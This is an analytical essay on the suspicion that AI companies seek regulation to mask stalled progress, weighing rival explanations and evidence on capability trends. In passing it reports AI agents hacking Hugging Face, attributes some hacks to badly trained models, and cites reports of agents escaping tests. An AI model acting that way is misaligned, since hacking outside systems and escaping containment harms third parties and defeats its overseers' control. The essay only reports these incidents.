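# The claim that AI companies call for regulation to hide stalled progress: the argument, its evidence and its weak points

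## What the claim says

The leading AI companies have been asking governments for regulation since at least 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the US Senate to license powerful models. In 2026 their chief executives also began to call for slower development. The masking claim is the suspicion, held by some commentators, that the companies' models have stopped improving and that a slowdown in the name of safety would give them a respectable explanation for the stall. The claim spread in September 2026, after the four biggest AI labs, despite years of feuds, all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

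### The companies and what they want

The claim concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Claude, led by Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Gemini, led by Demis Hassabis) and xAI (Grok, led by Elon Musk). They are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people, but they define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that treats AGI as a matter of degree, from "emerging" to "superhuman". Amodei avoids the term and writes of "powerful AI" instead.

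Nobody can measure how far off AGI is, because there is no agreement on what would count as reaching it. So in practice the masking claim has to be about capabilities, meaning what a model can do rather than how safe, cheap or popular it is. A stall is little or no improvement in capabilities over about a year despite rising spending. A shortfall is milder, with progress continuing but missing a date or level the company announced. A company that promised AGI by 2027 but had only a superb AI programmer by then would have fallen short without stalling. Companies also sometimes meet their targets. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

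Either kind of disappointment could be expensive, because investors have paid for progress that has not happened yet. A company is worth what investors expect it to earn, discounted for delay and risk, and a frontier developer's largest expected earnings come from models that do not exist. Suppose investors think a developer is worth $100 billion if its models stay as they are and $1,000 billion if they reach AGI, and consider the two outcomes equally likely. They would value it at $550 billion. If they then lower the chance of AGI to one in ten, then even if the company keeps all its customers, its value falls to $190 billion.

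Anthropic and OpenAI both had particular reason to care about their valuations in 2026. They were planning to sell shares to the public in listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a September article that EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, where academics write for general readers. The technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks the present business is worth very little. His *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) argues that the companies lose money with every new customer, and more with each generation of models, though the industry denies this.

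Investors also had doubts by the autumn. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cited a November survey by Bank of America in which a record net 38 per cent of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI (the net figure subtracts those who thought the reverse). In the same survey, 52 per cent expected at least one of the largest infrastructure providers to announce a spending cut within six months. An investor can doubt that the spending will be profitable and still believe that the models get better every month.

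The companies' requests range from testing before release to slower development. Amodei floated an agency that could test frontier models and block dangerous releases, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, and Hassabis wants a body that reviews models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Those insiders, who work at the AI companies, signed a statement in July urging Washington to support an international effort on tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Fortune (2026) noted that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in an essay that also proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, shared standards and eventually a global agreement. Musk and Altman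 backed the call. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that China would catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

The companies' stated reason is that capabilities are advancing too fast. Altman spoke of pacing after OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause training. He told a podcast that society might need time to "harden" around the new capability levels (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on making models reliably do what people intend. The masking claim is that the companies say progress is too fast in order to hide that it has stalled.

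### Who makes the claim

The suspicion predated the September calls. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the race at the frontier seemed "sort of paused", and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler asked whether this was a breather or "something more", and noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. The lull had lasted only a few weeks, which is much too short to count as a stall, and it would look the same whether a company was holding a model back out of caution or had nothing to release.

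The clearest statement of the masking claim is in the article from The Conversation: a coordinated safety pause "could be a convenient public reason for a plateau in ...". This is the last of several possible benefits to the companies that the article lists. A pause could also put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. Overstretched labs, which still have enormous sums to earn back, could recover and turn to profits.

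The article supports the claim with two "speedbumps": new high-quality training data is getting harder to find, and the data centres needed for further progress are hard to build. Both are reasons to expect slower progress at some point, but neither shows that a model has failed to improve, and the same article begins with the dangers of "new, rapidly improving systems". The most natural reading of EconoTimes' text is that a pause would be a handy explanation for a plateau if one came.

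Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, went further. In a Substack column of 14 September, he attacked the chief executives' calls and gave four motives for them: protecting a monopoly, obstructing smaller competitors, lifting valuations before the share listings, and covering up a slowdown in technical progress. This account comes from DoNews' *伯里批AI巨头呼吁减速实为谋利* (2026), a short item, labelled as AI-generated, on a Chinese technology site, so Burry's exact wording may have been more or less careful. As reported, the column comes closest to fully asserting the masking claim, but it lists masking last among the four motives and alleges that progress has slowed, not that it has stalled.

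The motives Burry attributes to AI companies are connected. If the best models stop improving, the companies behind can catch up by carrying on, so the leader has both a stall to hide and a new reason to want barriers to competitors. Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics of the slowdown already worry it would entrench the largest labs just as others are trying to catch up. But leaders whose models are improving quickly would also want barriers, to stay ahead. The wish for barriers belongs to the charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own rules to keep competitors out.

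Burry also argued that today's language models lack real reasoning ability and pose no threat of human extinction. If there is no such threat, the companies' stated reason for wanting regulation is a bad one, and it becomes natural to look for another. But an executive who sincerely overestimates the danger could call for regulation without a hidden motive.

Other commentators share the suspicion without saying that capabilities have stalled. In *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, written for the science and technology site Futurism, Tangermann (2026) cites the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who thinks that the big companies may hope to stop lesser American rivals from catching up and that OpenAI could "save cash on R&D". Tangermann also cites Doctorow's view that the industry and the press may be exaggerating how dangerous the recent hacks were. Each of these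 could be true even if a company's models were improving faster than ever. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that he had been leaning towards seeing the calls as "purely performative", but then decided that this almost did not matter because neither the United States nor China meant to slow down.

Sky News Arabia's *توقيت مريب.. لماذا يطالب قادة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتباطؤ؟* (2026), a title that begins "Suspicious timing", opens by comparing AI companies to a drug company that spends years promoting a revolutionary cure for most diseases and attracts billions from investors. Before the drug goes on wide sale, the company suddenly announces that it may also be dangerous and that its development and use must slow down. Anyone hearing this will wonder whether the cure works. But drugs that work often have dangerous side effects, so the same story could describe an effective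 drug. The comparison also leaves out that AI companies already sell their product. Customers can check whether this year's model does more than last year's, though they cannot check the unreleased models on which much of the companies' valuations depends.

MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), from the magazine's Japanese edition, gives a less flattering explanation of the hacks than the companies do. It attributes them to models whose training had gone wrong, rather than to models that had become too clever, and raises the question of whether the companies are hurrying to contain a risk or to limit the damage to themselves. If that is right, the hacks are weaker evidence of fast progress than they first appear. They still aren't evidence of a stall, because a badly trained model can be more capable than its predecessor, and more dangerous for that reason.

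One account hostile to the companies contradicts the masking claim. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concludes that the American companies' real motive is market dominance. Its evidence is that they are accelerating in areas including computing power and new models. A reader who finds the companies insincere on those grounds cannot also believe that their progress has stalled.

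### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in steps. It needs the following:

1. The capabilities of frontier models have stalled.
2. The companies know it.
3. Admitting it would cost them a great deal.
4. Regulation, or an agreed slowdown, would hide it.
5. Hiding it is the main reason why they ask for regulation or a slowdown.

Without the first premise, there is nothing to hide. Without the second, the companies may be in trouble, but they are not covering anything up. If admitting a stall would do the companies little harm, they could simply admit it. If regulation would expose a stall, for example because outside testers might publish flat results, asking for it would be a strange way to conceal one. The fifth premise makes concealment a motive for seeking regulation rather than a convenient side effect.

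The second premise is slightly stronger than the argument needs, because a company that wrongly believed its progress had ended would have the same reason to look for cover. Likewise, for the third and fourth premises, the argument needs only that executives expect a confession to be ruinous and a slowdown to hide the problem. The first premise does have to be true, because commentators who talk of a plateau are making a claim about the technology. If the models are in fact improving, all that remains of the argument is that a few executives have mistaken fears.

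The claim holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole claim at about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). At 60 per cent each, the figure is under 8 per cent. A strong case for one premise therefore cannot make up for weak support for the others. This arithmetic does not refute the claim, because a defender may be nearly certain of several premises, and one leaked set of test results showing no improvement could settle the first two together.

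The last step, from benefit to motive, gets the least argument. The first four premises, if true, show that the companies would benefit from a slowdown. Suppose a restaurant owner who is losing customers reports a gas leak, and inspectors close the place for a month. The closure hides the loss of customers, but the owner may also have smelled gas. A critic therefore has to show that the companies would probably not have made these calls if their models had been improving quickly. Neither the article in The Conversation nor the summary of Burry's column contains an argument for this, and neither presents the plateau as the main reason for the calls.

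### A strong version and a weak one

Versions of the claim also differ in how much plotting they assume. In the strong version, the heads of the frontier developers know that progress has stalled and have agreed to present the halt as caution. This requires trust between companies that, as EconoTimes notes, have a history of suing, insulting and undercutting one another. Each would have to tell its rivals the fact most damaging to its own share sale. The many employees who signed the July statement, some of whom work on the models, would also have to be either unaware of the stall or silent about it.

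The four labs took the same position within nine hours, but this is only weak evidence of coordination. Amodei published a long essay, and Musk replied on X that "Dario is right", which takes no planning. The calls for regulation could also be a deliberate cover story without any agreement between the labs. Each chief executive might see disappointing results at their own lab, notice that a rival had just offered a dignified way out, and take it.

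In the weak version of the claim, nobody has to lie. A stall makes a slowdown easier to accept, perhaps without anyone admitting it to themselves. For example, an executive might have worried about dangerous models for years but never slowed down, because a six-month delay would have left a competitor with a much better product. Now the next model promises to be only slightly better than the last, so the same delay would sacrifice very little. That makes the executive willing to support a slowdown, while truthfully feeling that the worry is an old one.

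This version drops much of the five-premise argument. It still requires that progress has stalled, but the company need only vaguely sense that returns are falling, not know it. The harm of admitting the stall and the usefulness of hiding it may play no part, and the stall contributes to the decision instead of being the main reason for it. The word "convenient" in The Conversation's sentence fits this version. Burry's charge, as DoNews relays it, is closer to the strong version because a cover-up is deliberate, though the summary does not mention any agreement between the companies.

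The two versions also differ in what evidence would refute them. Proof that Amodei and Altman sincerely believe their warnings about the danger would refute the strong version but not the weak one, which doesn't depend on their being insincere. Proof that capabilities kept rising quickly up to the time of the calls would refute both.

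## Other accusations that are confused with this one

Most critics of the companies' calls for regulation accuse them of something other than hiding a stall. Some say that the companies want to shut out competitors, and others that talk of danger is good advertising. Still others think that the labs need time to turn their models into a business, or that they don't intend to slow down at all. Burry's column combined the charge of shutting out competitors with the claim that the companies are hiding a stall. Several of these other motives make most sense if the models are good and getting better, so evidence for them can count against a stall.

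### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries tend to seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things for them that firms can't do for themselves, such as paying subsidies, keeping out newcomers, holding back substitutes and fixing prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

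Voters put up with such rules because each voter pays so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $5 a year each and brings five firms $100 million each. No household will hire a lobbyist over $5, but each firm could spend millions defending the rule and still keep most of the gain.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why these rules often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers support it because they profit when the legal shops close. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the ban. The bootleggers' support doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about drinking. In AI, the same company could sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it.

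Tobacco is the best-known case. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Health campaigners supported the law, and so did Philip Morris, which had about half of the American market. Its two largest competitors, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than the market leader does. It also allowed cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 to stay on the market, while newer products had to pass a federal review or show that they were substantially equivalent to an old one.

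Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied Philip Morris's internal documents in 2005, found that the company also hoped regulation would repair a public image that was hurting its share price and political influence. But it was not hiding a stall, because published figures already showed that American cigarette sales had been falling since the early 1980s.

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of government-approved AI companies from startups and open-source software. Andreessen had an interest too, since his firm invests in startups. That October the AI researcher Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because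 they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Neither man's argument depended on AI progress having stalled, and Andreessen assumed throughout his essay that AI would become enormously powerful.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the same charge against Amodei's plan of November 2026, whose requirements include risk assessments and independent audits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." A fixed cost does not grow with a company's sales. If audits and assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue of $20 billion, but half of a startup's revenue of $40 million. Sacks added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build for themselves.

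VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers from a law could meet most of Sacks's objection, but the law would then not cover those models. Whether the exemption is worth the risk depends on how dangerous small models are, which a big lab's wish for less competition doesn't settle.

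The suspicion of capture is common enough that Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the companies' pleas and then raises it in one sentence, without argument. It fits some of the facts, but the AI case differs from the tobacco case in how competitors reacted. Philip Morris's large competitors fought the 2009 law because it would help preserve Marlboro's lead. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea. If this is capture, it is more likely a joint effort by the big labs to keep out small ones than an attempt by Anthropic to hold its place against OpenAI.

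Capture also requires politicians willing to provide the protection. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability. By the end of November, the companies had obtained no new federal laws. Public pleading therefore looks like a poor way to lobby for barriers, though companies sometimes choose poor lobbying tactics.

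### Fear as advertising

A second group of critics thinks that warnings about AI help to sell it. If a company says that its product might end civilisation, a customer may conclude that the product is probably capable enough for routine work such as accounting.

These critics often borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who introduced it in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel mainly complained that academics and journalists took technology companies' boasts at face value and predicted terrible results instead of wonderful ones. A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds has accepted and spread the company's claim that the app is extremely persuasive, while neglecting duller problems, such as products that don't work. The later accusation against AI companies goes further, because it holds that the companies now make the frightening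 predictions themselves.

Statements from 2026 that could work this way are easy to find. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that AI "vastly beyond our understanding" might also be beyond human control. An investor could take this as a sign that OpenAI expects to be able to build such AI. On the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Any honest warning about what a model can do also shows what it can do, so the fact that a warning makes the product look impressive is weak evidence that the company issued it for that purpose.

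Doctorow's suspicion that the industry and the press exaggerated the summer's hacks also belongs here, as does some of what Sacks said in September. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Coxon had publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which would have been a strange thing for Anthropic to arrange as publicity.

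The advertising theory explains the warnings better than it explains the request to slow down. Buyers may want a model more if they hear that it is frighteningly capable, but a delay to the next one gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that the pledges had unsettled some startups that buy from the two labs. Berkowitz summarised the position the four big labs took in September as putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost, which is not an obvious way to attract investors shortly before a share sale.

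Warnings used as advertising usually depend on impressive capabilities, because customers can try the released models and will notice if the warnings are absurd. But a company with a disappointing unreleased model could claim that it was too dangerous to release, and so look both powerful and responsible. Here the advertising theory comes closest to the masking claim, since one false statement would both sell the company's technology and hide its failure. The bluff works only while nobody outside the company can check it, so the encryption attack, which outsiders could examine, was a poor candidate. Experts said that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group.

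### Time for the business to catch up

A third theory, more charitable to the executives, is that they are worried about safety and that a slower race would also solve some of their business problems.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, put forward the fullest version. Thompson (2026) argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that Amodei's call for pacing was motivated by a real concern about safety, but that it "also happens to address several distinct problems faced by the frontier labs". Thompson calls these problems overhangs and thinks they have formed because the models are improving so fast. Slower improvement would shrink them. The concession that Amodei is sincere carries some weight because Thompson is a critic of the safety movement, and in the same article compares its psychology to that of a religion that treats questions as heresy.

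The first problem is what Thompson calls the capability overhang, which usually means the gap between what models can already do and what people use them for. Thompson had argued in the spring that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had become so useful and needed so much computing power that the data centre boom was not a bubble, and had predicted good profits for Anthropic and OpenAI in the same article. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects it to files, tools and instructions. If the two work well only when one company builds both, customers can't easily replace the model with a cheaper one, and the company can charge more.

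By September Thompson was less sure. Building a harness at home had proved difficult but possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also told Thompson that Microsoft uses a single harness that can run its own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's or ones anybody can download. If customers can change models that easily, a lab needs to offer them something else, such as a product they have built their work around. That takes time, and a company that must also release a better model every few months has little to spare. A lab in this position would benefit from a slower race because its models are improving quickly.

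Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, also looked for the explanation in the companies' finances. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. This could hold even if the race is still producing better models, because a shareholder can object to a race that costs more than it brings in.

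Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, wrote that the labs must pay for successive rounds of research while also securing enough computing power to serve rapidly growing demand. A coordinated slowdown could ease some of that strain, but Hsiao noted that public evidence does not establish that cost was the reason for the September calls.

It's worth asking why the labs would need coordination to save money. Suppose two labs each earn $15 billion a year from customers, and each can spend $10 billion on training a better model. If only one of them trains, it takes most of the other's customers and earns $28 billion, leaving the other with $2 billion. After paying for training, the results are:

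| | The other lab trains | The other lab doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab trains** | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| **This lab doesn't train** | $2 billion | $15 billion |

Each lab does better by training, whatever the other does. So both train and end up with $5 billion each, although they could have had $15 billion each if neither had trained. A law that stopped both would make each $10 billion better off.

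If progress has stalled, the extra $10 billion buys no improvement and attracts no customers. A lab that trains ends up with $5 billion and a lab that doesn't keeps $15 billion, whatever its competitor does, so either lab could stop on its own. The wish to save money therefore explains a call for a *joint* slowdown much better if training still works. A lab that knew of a general stall would need a different reason to involve the government, such as wanting an excuse. The exception is a lab that has run out of ideas but fears that its competitor hasn't, because it would still want the competitor to stop.

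### Insincerity

The last of the four accusations is that the companies don't mean what they say. The journalist Alex Shultz published a version of it on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) compares what the industry says about danger with how it behaves. Shultz writes that the labs were slow to admit that their agents had escaped from tests, showed little concern when they did admit it, and had closer ties to the Pentagon than outsiders had realised. Shultz also cites a report in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building a system to keep track of activists who oppose rapid AI development, and describes researchers discussing the odds of human extinction in the tone of people betting on an election.

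Shultz criticises the whistleblowers too. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only a few months, and Shultz wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen there. But Shultz doesn't think the technology is a fraud. Although usually sceptical about whether AI is viable, Shultz writes that AI's part in solving a famous mathematical problem was the kind of feat that makes sceptics waver.

Much of this is a reason to distrust the companies in general rather than evidence about pacing. A lab could sell models to the military and keep files on its critics while sincerely wanting everyone to train new models more slowly. Sacks had a more direct argument. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, since they could go slower if they think they are going too fast.

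The labs answer that a lab that stops alone loses its customers and the race goes on without it, as in the first table above. Amodei made this point in November, writing that the only way to make sure that everyone complies "is to mandate it in law". This is a good answer to the demand that one lab stop completely, but a weaker one to the demand that it slow down a little. Amodei seems to accept this limit, since he disclosed in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

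In June, Thompson (2026) made a different accusation in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic believes what it says about safety and that this belief gives it licence to favour its own business aggressively. On this view, the executives sincerely think that being the responsible company requires them to win. Thompson's later article says the results include attempts to come between software companies and their customers, collect sensitive customer data and secretly sabotage would-be competitors.

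The charge of insincerity sounds like the masking claim because both are accusations of deception, but they differ on what the companies want. Shultz thinks that they don't want to slow down. According to the masking claim, they do want a slowdown and are lying about the reason. If governments offered a binding worldwide pause, the companies Shultz describes would look for a way out of it, while companies hiding stalled progress would sign at once.

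### What each accusation implies about capabilities

| Accusation | What the company wants | What this implies about its models | What a stall would do to the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Protection from competitors | Good enough to be worth protecting | Could strengthen it if competitors are catching up, but would shrink the future profits at stake |
| Fear as advertising | To impress customers and investors | Impressive, or impossible for outsiders to check | Would weaken it, except for claims about unreleased models |
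| Time for the business to catch up | A cheaper race and time to build products | Improving faster than the company can profit from them | Would remove most of it |
| Insincerity | A reputation for caution while it keeps racing | Still improving, or expected to | Would weaken it, because the race would have less to offer |
| Masking | An excuse for the lack of progress | No longer improving | The motive depends on it |

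Regulation that keeps out competitors is worth more to AI companies in a growing market. If it keeps a tenth of customers away from newcomers, it is worth $1 billion a year in a $10 billion market, and $10 billion a year if better models make that market ten times bigger. Warnings used as advertising also benefit from progress, because each new model gives the company something new to warn about. Evidence that the labs want to protect a booming business therefore makes it less likely that they are hiding stalled progress.

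Defenders of the masking claim can reply that a leading company whose models had stopped improving would want both barriers to competitors and an excuse for the lack of progress, and that a pause in the name of safety would provide both. The tobacco case shows that a company in a similar position can want such barriers, since Philip Morris sought regulation when its market was shrinking and its main product had changed little in decades.

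The motives of hiding a stall and holding back competitors are compatible only if four conditions hold. The company's present models must earn enough to be worth defending even if they never improve. Its competitors must be able to catch up, which they can do if they are copying methods the leader has already found. The rules must hurt competitors more than the leader. Expensive audits would mainly affect companies too small to pay for them, but a general ban on training more capable models would favor the leader only if it also stopped competitors from reaching the leader's level. Finally, investors must be unable to see the stall for themselves.

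The last condition is hard to combine with the second. Competitors who catch up will either get stuck at the same level, which shows everybody that progress has stopped, or keep going, which shows that the former leader has fallen behind. So the excuse has to work before they catch up, or the rules have to prevent them from catching up. The combination is most plausible for a company that has only just stalled, has a clear lead and can expect new rules soon. It is less plausible as an explanation for four labs at once, because at most one of them can be in the lead, and the others would be giving up their chance to overtake it.

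Even where the combination is coherent, it can't be more probable than capture alone, because it requires more to be true. Evidence that a lab wants protection, such as Sacks's point about fixed costs, supports the masking claim only if a stalled lab would want that protection more than an improving one would.

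## Has progress stalled?

The first of the five premises is the easiest for outsiders to check, because the companies sell their models and independent organisations test them. But people who say AI has "hit a wall" can mean four different things, some of which can be true while the models keep improving.

### Four kinds of wall

"Stalled progress" often refers to training runs that bring smaller gains as they grow. A developer makes a language model by "pretraining" it on an enormous body of text, and for years the surest way to improve the model was to do more pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power spent on training. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and another 11 per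 cent cut takes another tenfold increase. So returns were diminishing long before anyone said that progress had hit a wall. A developer that can't afford ten times more computing power can still look for better training methods, or give the model more time to work on each question.

Other people who say progress has stalled mean that the training data is running out. In the first version of *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In their 2024 revision, they put the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. This shortage is one of the two "speedbumps" in The Conversation's article. But *Will We Run Out of Data?* also describes ways around it, including model-generated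 text and methods that learn more from each example.

Scores can also stop rising because a test has become too easy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, found it harder to compare the best models as one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) after another "saturated", meaning that the models got nearly everything right. In October 2025 it introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than three dozen benchmarks. The index calculates a model's score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C−D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a = 1, three successive improvements of two units each raise its score to 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent, so the third adds less than 2 percentage points, compared with 38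 for the first, for the same gain in capability.

The masking claim requires that progress in useful work has stalled, so that newer models can do little of value that older ones couldn't. A flat benchmark score would be good evidence of this if there were still plenty of room to improve, but not if the score were already near 100 per cent, because the test would then be too easy to measure further progress.

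### The reports of November 2024

Within a few days in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that leading labs were getting less than they had hoped from larger models. Siegler quoted Bloomberg's account in *The AI Wall*. According to that account, OpenAI had finished a first round of training on a very large model called Orion, which two people familiar with it said had missed the company's target. Orion did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, and improved less on OpenAI's earlier models than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5. Bloomberg also reported that Google's next Gemini was disappointing people inside the company and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. These reports deserve weight because they came from people close to the work and because three labs had similar trouble at once.

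The AI critic Gary Marcus, who had warned since 2022 that progress would hit a wall, told TIME that "it seems like we are stuck". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. However, he had just founded a company with less computing power than its rivals and stood to benefit if size stopped mattering. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had a milder explanation. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought they had expected far too much, such as a model that could already write a doctoral thesis.

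The reports seem to have been right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI's o1, released in full the previous December, had already scored 142.7. o1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. TIME reported that people at OpenAI called the preview version "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the underlying model was about as large as GPT-4 and that reasoning had let it outscore the much larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining had run into trouble, but OpenAI had found another way to improve its models before newspapers reported the problem.

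### The disappointment with GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the argument. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* described the model as slightly better than earlier ones at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to get the previous model back. Newport argued that pretraining had stopped producing large gains after GPT-4, so the companies had turned to post-training, which refines a finished model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one. Post-training could produce impressive benchmark scores without the broad improvements of earlier years. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024.

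The measurements from that month don't show a stall. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing GPT-5 at 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, so GPT-5's score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points above the best model of June 2025, almost exactly on the straight line that Epoch AI later drew through the record-setting reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. Another measure is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder.

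A reader of that thread took the result as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which progress keeps speeding up. That was a reasonable conclusion. GPT-5 fell short of what people had expected, but it still improved on its predecessors by about as much as the trend implied.

Later evidence is more consistent with Newport's point about narrow gains. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. It added that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

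### Zitron's argument

Ed Zitron, who writes a widely read newsletter attacking the AI industry, argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026) that the slowdown had come. His first argument is about financing. Companies have planned data centres totalling 190 gigawatts, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of each gigawatt at $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron gives the total as $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but at Huang's prices it would be $15 trillion to $19 trillion, which would make the problem worse. Lenders would need to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Zitron estimates that they now provide about $250 billion. To sustain itself, the industry would need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030.

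This may be right about finance, and it would eventually affect capabilities, because developers need to borrow to build. But it is a forecast that progress will become unaffordable, and none of these figures measures what a model can do. Customer spending was also growing faster than before. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

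Zitron has also said outright that models aren't getting better. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, quotes him as saying in December 2024 that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by at least 10 points in the year before the first statement and by 12 in the year before the second. Luu notes that Zitron did admit to limited improvement in mid-2026.

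Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, and threw out predictions that nobody could test. He found that Zitron's predictions were generally wrong, and so was the reasoning behind them. For example, Zitron said that Google's boss should be fired over a forecast of 500 million Gemini users, but Gemini reached 750 million. A chatbot chose the sample, and Luu expects that his post contains several errors. But Luu doesn't work for an AI lab, has also criticised futurists who promised too much, and thinks that one of the most popular measures of AI progress is meaningless. Zitron's poor record is a reason not to take his word that progress has stalled, though it doesn't refute his argument about debt.

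### Epoch AI's index and the summer of 2026

Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that set records on its index, using data up to 1 September 2026. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by about 6 points a year. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the record rose by 14 points a year.

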